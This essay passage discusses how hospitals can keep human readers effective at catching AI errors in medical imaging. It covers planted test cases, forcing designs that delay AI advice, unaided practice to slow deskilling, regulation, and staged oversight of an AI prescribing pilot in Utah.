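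Feedback on ordinary cases can make people more inclined to answer "nothing there". Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a stronger shift towards that answer in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare targets are. It is therefore better to give immediate feedback on planted cases. Fast feedback on routine scans would help to calibrate trust, but it could also make readers less willing to report a target. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses had the opposite effect and made people too ready to report cancer.

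Measuring a reader's detection rate reliably also takes many planted cases. Suppose a hospital plants one a day, or about 20 a month. A reader who truly catches 80% will often score anywhere from about 62% to 98% in a month. After 200 planted cases, the range narrows to between 74% and 86%, so results are useful yearly but not monthly. Yet in breast screening, one planted cancer in 100 scans would already outnumber the real ones, so the score would describe how well the reader searches when cancer seems more common than it is.

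To test how well readers supervise the AI, the hospital would have to plant wrong AI answers, such as a "healthy" result for a scan with a known tumour. Noticing these errors would lower a reader's trust in the AI. In the earlier example, the trust of a reader who caught three quarters of the AI's errors settled at 0.93. If the hospital planted two errors a day among 60 delegated scans and the reader noticed them all, trust would fall to 0.86. The reader would check more, as intended, but would also underrate the AI unless they disregarded errors that turned out to be planted.

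### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. Two designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three forcing designs held them back, one until people had given their own answer, one for 30 seconds, and one until people clicked a button. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to replace.

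| | Without AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Since overall accuracy was about the same in both kinds of design, forcing must also have lowered accuracy when the advice was correct. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people were right about 72% of the time when correct advice appeared immediately, and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

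The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. People found these designs more complex. They also tended to give higher ratings to the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that let its readers vote on an interface might choose the wrong one. The benefit was clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, which included the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

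Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did especially poorly among people who take less pleasure in thinking. This may be because a pause helps only if people can use it to find the error. Looking at a plate of food for longer can reveal the rice, but rereading a case file can't reveal whether a patient will become violent. The same paper describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. In both cases, the design seems to help only if people can make a useful check with reasonable effort.

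Software can also undo the design by accident. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, before opening an examination, radiologists could see in their list of waiting cases whether the AI had tagged it as normal. The software also offered a separate list of "normal" examinations for faster reading, and some radiologists worked through all of these first. A radiologist who does this knows the AI's opinion before looking at the scans. They also read a series of scans in which cancer is even rarer than usual, which makes people more likely to miss it.

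Requiring a full first judgement on every scan would remove most of the time the AI saves. A hospital could instead require one on a random sample of scans, or for the decisions that are hardest to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that AI agents stop and ask for human verification when a permissible request is ambiguous in context. The benefit depends on how well the system recognises ambiguity. A random sample avoids this weakness because it also includes cases where the AI was confident but wrong.

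### Keeping a skill in use

The most direct way to protect skill is to work regularly without the AI. In studies, people who could occasionally use a skill lost accuracy more slowly, and pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. Neither finding shows how many scans a radiologist needs to read without AI. To find out, researchers could assign radiologists to do 5%, 15% or 30% of their work unaided for a year, then test them all without AI.

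Practising without AI may harm patients. In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, readers found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. If a hospital read a random tenth of its scans without AI and the same difference applied, it would find 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. The hospital can avoid most of this loss by having readers record their own judgement first and then showing them the AI's answer before the report becomes final. Readers still get practice, and they can immediately compare their judgement with the AI's. This takes more of their time, and they may search less carefully if they know that the AI will look afterwards, so the hospital should score their first judgements and tell them the results.

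Radiologists can practise on old scans with known outcomes, much as pilots practise in a flight simulator. This puts no patient at risk and can make up for cases lost to delegation. A radiologist who delegates 60% of the scans at random would see the rare tumour from the earlier example only four or five times a year. One archived example a month would add 12 more, each followed immediately by the right answer. Spreading the examples over the year should also slow forgetting.

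What people practise matters as much as how many hours they practise. The airline pilots who flew without automation had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with controlling the aircraft. A comparable exercise for an image reader is to work out why a plausible AI answer on a scan is wrong. The practice set should also contain many normal scans, because a set full of tumours could teach readers to expect disease. Measurements from ordinary shifts are still needed, even when readers score well in practice.

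### Hints and tasks kept for learners

Trainees need help that leaves them the work they should learn from. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, a tutor that gave hints but not answers avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot did. Park and colleagues interpret this as a case of less delegation, in which people keep skill in proportion to the share of the work they still do. That fits the result, but the size of the share doesn't show which part of the work they do. If a tutor for radiology trainees suggests looking again at the upper left of the image, it has already done the search, and the trainees only have to recognize what is there. They still have to search if it asks whether they have compared both breasts.

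Withholding part of an answer may be better for learning than for checking. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions made people less likely to rely on wrong answers than no explanation did, but complete solutions worked better still. Someone who has to verify an answer benefits from seeing all the steps. A hospital might therefore want the same AI to show part of its answer to a trainee in a practice session, but the full answer and its steps to a senior reader who is about to sign a report.

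Supervisors can also keep whole tasks away from the AI so that trainees learn by doing them. Tsim and colleagues sort the tasks of medical trainees into four groups. In "Substitute" tasks, the AI does what the trainee does not yet know how to do. In "Complement" tasks, a trainee with established expertise and the AI together achieve something that neither could alone. In "Aid" tasks, the trainee does the reasoning and critically evaluates the AI's support. "Non-Negotiable" tasks stay with the trainee and a human expert, either because they need judgement that the AI cannot supply or because the loss of learning would be unacceptable.

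Which group a task belongs in depends on the trainee, so the task should change groups as the trainee improves. Tsim and colleagues argue that much of what others call misuse of AI is putting a task in the wrong group. Trainees are poorly placed to sort tasks themselves. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 teams working with simulated patients, in which teachers rated diagnostic accuracy at 23% to 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussion within the team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it.

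The scheme is a proposal, and researchers have yet to test its predictions. Its first group also needs a supervisor to check the AI's work, because a trainee who cannot do a task cannot check the AI's version of it. The scheme therefore takes up supervisors' time, and it slows work on tasks that the AI could have finished at once.

### When practice is worth its cost

In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) ask how much people should use an AI that is sometimes unavailable. When the AI is unavailable, people have to do the task with whatever skill they have kept. The best choice is to use the AI whenever possible for some tasks and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often the AI is available.

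A small calculation shows why these three quantities matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not the model from the paper. Suppose each scan of a certain kind that a reader interprets alone closes 2% of the gap between their accuracy and 100%, while accuracy fades at a rate of 10% a month. If the reader interprets n such scans alone each month, their accuracy settles at

long-run accuracy = 0.02n / (0.02n + 0.1)

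The AI is right on 80% of these scans. The table shows the share that the reader and the AI together get right in the long run.

| Scans of this kind per month | Never using the AI | Using it whenever possible, with access 90% of the time | Using it whenever possible, with access 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 77% | 82% |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 65% |
| 2 | 29% | 72% | 48% |

With 50 scans a month, the reader gets enough practice to beat the AI and should leave it off. With two a month, the reader never becomes good, and the AI is the better choice however often it fails to run. With ten a month, the middle row, the choice depends on how often the AI is available. The AI is more accurate than a reader who never uses it, but using an AI that is missing half of the time lowers overall accuracy because the reader does so badly on the remaining scans. Slower forgetting would also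 reverse the answer for an AI that was available 90% of the time. If accuracy faded half as fast, the reader with ten scans a month would get 80% right alone and 75% with that AI.

Using the AI for only some of these scans is never the best choice in this calculation. With ten scans a month and 90% access, a reader who used the AI for half the scans where it was available would get 65% right, less than if they always or never used it, because they would lose much of their practice and much of the AI's help. Partial use makes sense when the cases differ. Caosun and Aral found a moderate level of delegation best because their workers hand over the easiest tasks first. A department might always use the AI for one kind of scan and never for another, so its readers would use it for part of their work overall.

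The calculation counts every error equally and assumes nobody checks the AI. If scans that arrive during an outage are more urgent than others, or if readers need their skill to catch the AI's mistakes, practice is worth more than the table shows.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Every hour clinicians spend practising a skill takes time from patients, and new technology has always made some skills unnecessary. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* lists archers, scribes and secretaries among those whose work disappeared, and notes that society progressed each time. A department that preserved everything its radiologists could do in 2020 would spend money on some abilities that no longer help anyone. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist interviewed by Scientific American, hopes that people who know about skill loss will consider which skills they want to keep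 and which they are willing to outsource.

A useful way to decide which skills to protect is to ask whether anyone must do the task, or judge the result, when the system fails. Copying books by hand can be allowed to lapse, because a printer whose press breaks can wait for a repair and any reader can spot a smudged page. Doctors still need to be able to find tumours, because patients arrive while the AI is down and its worst failures come without warning, so someone must be able to recognise when a confident answer is wrong.

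Many tasks fall between these two. If an AI turns a radiologist's spoken notes into a report, the radiologist no longer needs to write reports quickly but still has to read them critically. If the AI calculates a tumour's volume from an outline, a second program can check the result, and the radiologist has little need to be able to do the calculation by hand. Tomašev and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify, which need less trust in whoever does them, and tasks that need expensive oversight.

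Whether a skill needs continuous practice also depends on how soon it must be used. An accountant who has forgotten a procedure may have a week to relearn it, whereas a pilot has seconds. When the work can wait, clear written instructions and a plan for retraining may take fewer resources than continuous practice.

The word "anyone" in the test need not mean everyone. Suppose 20 readers share 200 unaided scans a month. In the calculation above, ten scans each would keep all of them at 67% accuracy. If five readers did all 200, the 40 scans each would keep them at 89%, but the other 15 would get no unaided practice. The department would then have experts for outages and disputed cases, provided that one of the five is on duty and none of them leaves. This works only if the experts also check the AI's output, because the department could no longer rely on the other 15 to notice its mistakes.

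Some skills matter because others depend on them. Even if a hospital never again needs people to describe normal scans, a trainee who never learns to do so may not learn to recognise abnormal ones. The hospital can apply the test task by task for established experts, but for trainees it also has to consider what each task prepares them to learn.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2028 to AI that reads scans, which is usually part of a regulated medical device. It requires that the people overseeing the AI be able to remain aware of automation bias. That is a modest aim if, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded, training and instructions do not prevent the bias. A hospital could explain the bias to everyone who reads scans and still not know how many of the AI's errors they catch.

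Endoscopy's European professional society addresses the problem with an AI curriculum. The doctors who followed a language model's errors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which suggests that education alone may not be enough. A curriculum would be more likely to work if it included practice with every kind of AI error that matters in the clinic.

Aviation has gone further towards protecting skill. The US Federal Aviation Administration's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand in ordinary operations as well as in training. The alert is advisory and sets no minimum number of hours. An airline can follow it and still discourage manual flying through strict limits on deviations, which some pilots described as a "catch 22".

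Airport security comes closest to measuring how well human checkers perform. Becker and colleagues report that many countries require planted threat images, and that officers whose monthly detection falls below a set standard must retrain. The EU also limits officers to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. That rule addresses fatigue, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during such work.

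### Who checks the reviewers?

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot programme that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Oversight shrinks in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then physicians review decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and from then on they check a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do limited harm.

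Becker's Hospital Review describes stages that depend on the number of patients, but mentions no measure of how many wrong prescriptions the physicians would notice. Without that measure, a clean record is hard to interpret. If physicians who catch every error find none among 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 3%. If they catch only half of the errors, that limit rises to almost 6%, and if they catch a quarter, to almost 12%. Approving one sensible prescription after another is also the kind of task in which people begin to overlook rare errors.

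The state could use the same remedy as the airports by mixing 20 deliberately wrong prescriptions into the first 100 reviews and withdrawing them before they reach a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 18, the state would have some reason to loosen oversight. If they caught only ten, the clean record would be weak evidence of the AI's accuracy. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors, so the weekly samples should contain planted errors too. The state could then also see whether physicians stay attentive once they no longer review most prescriptions.
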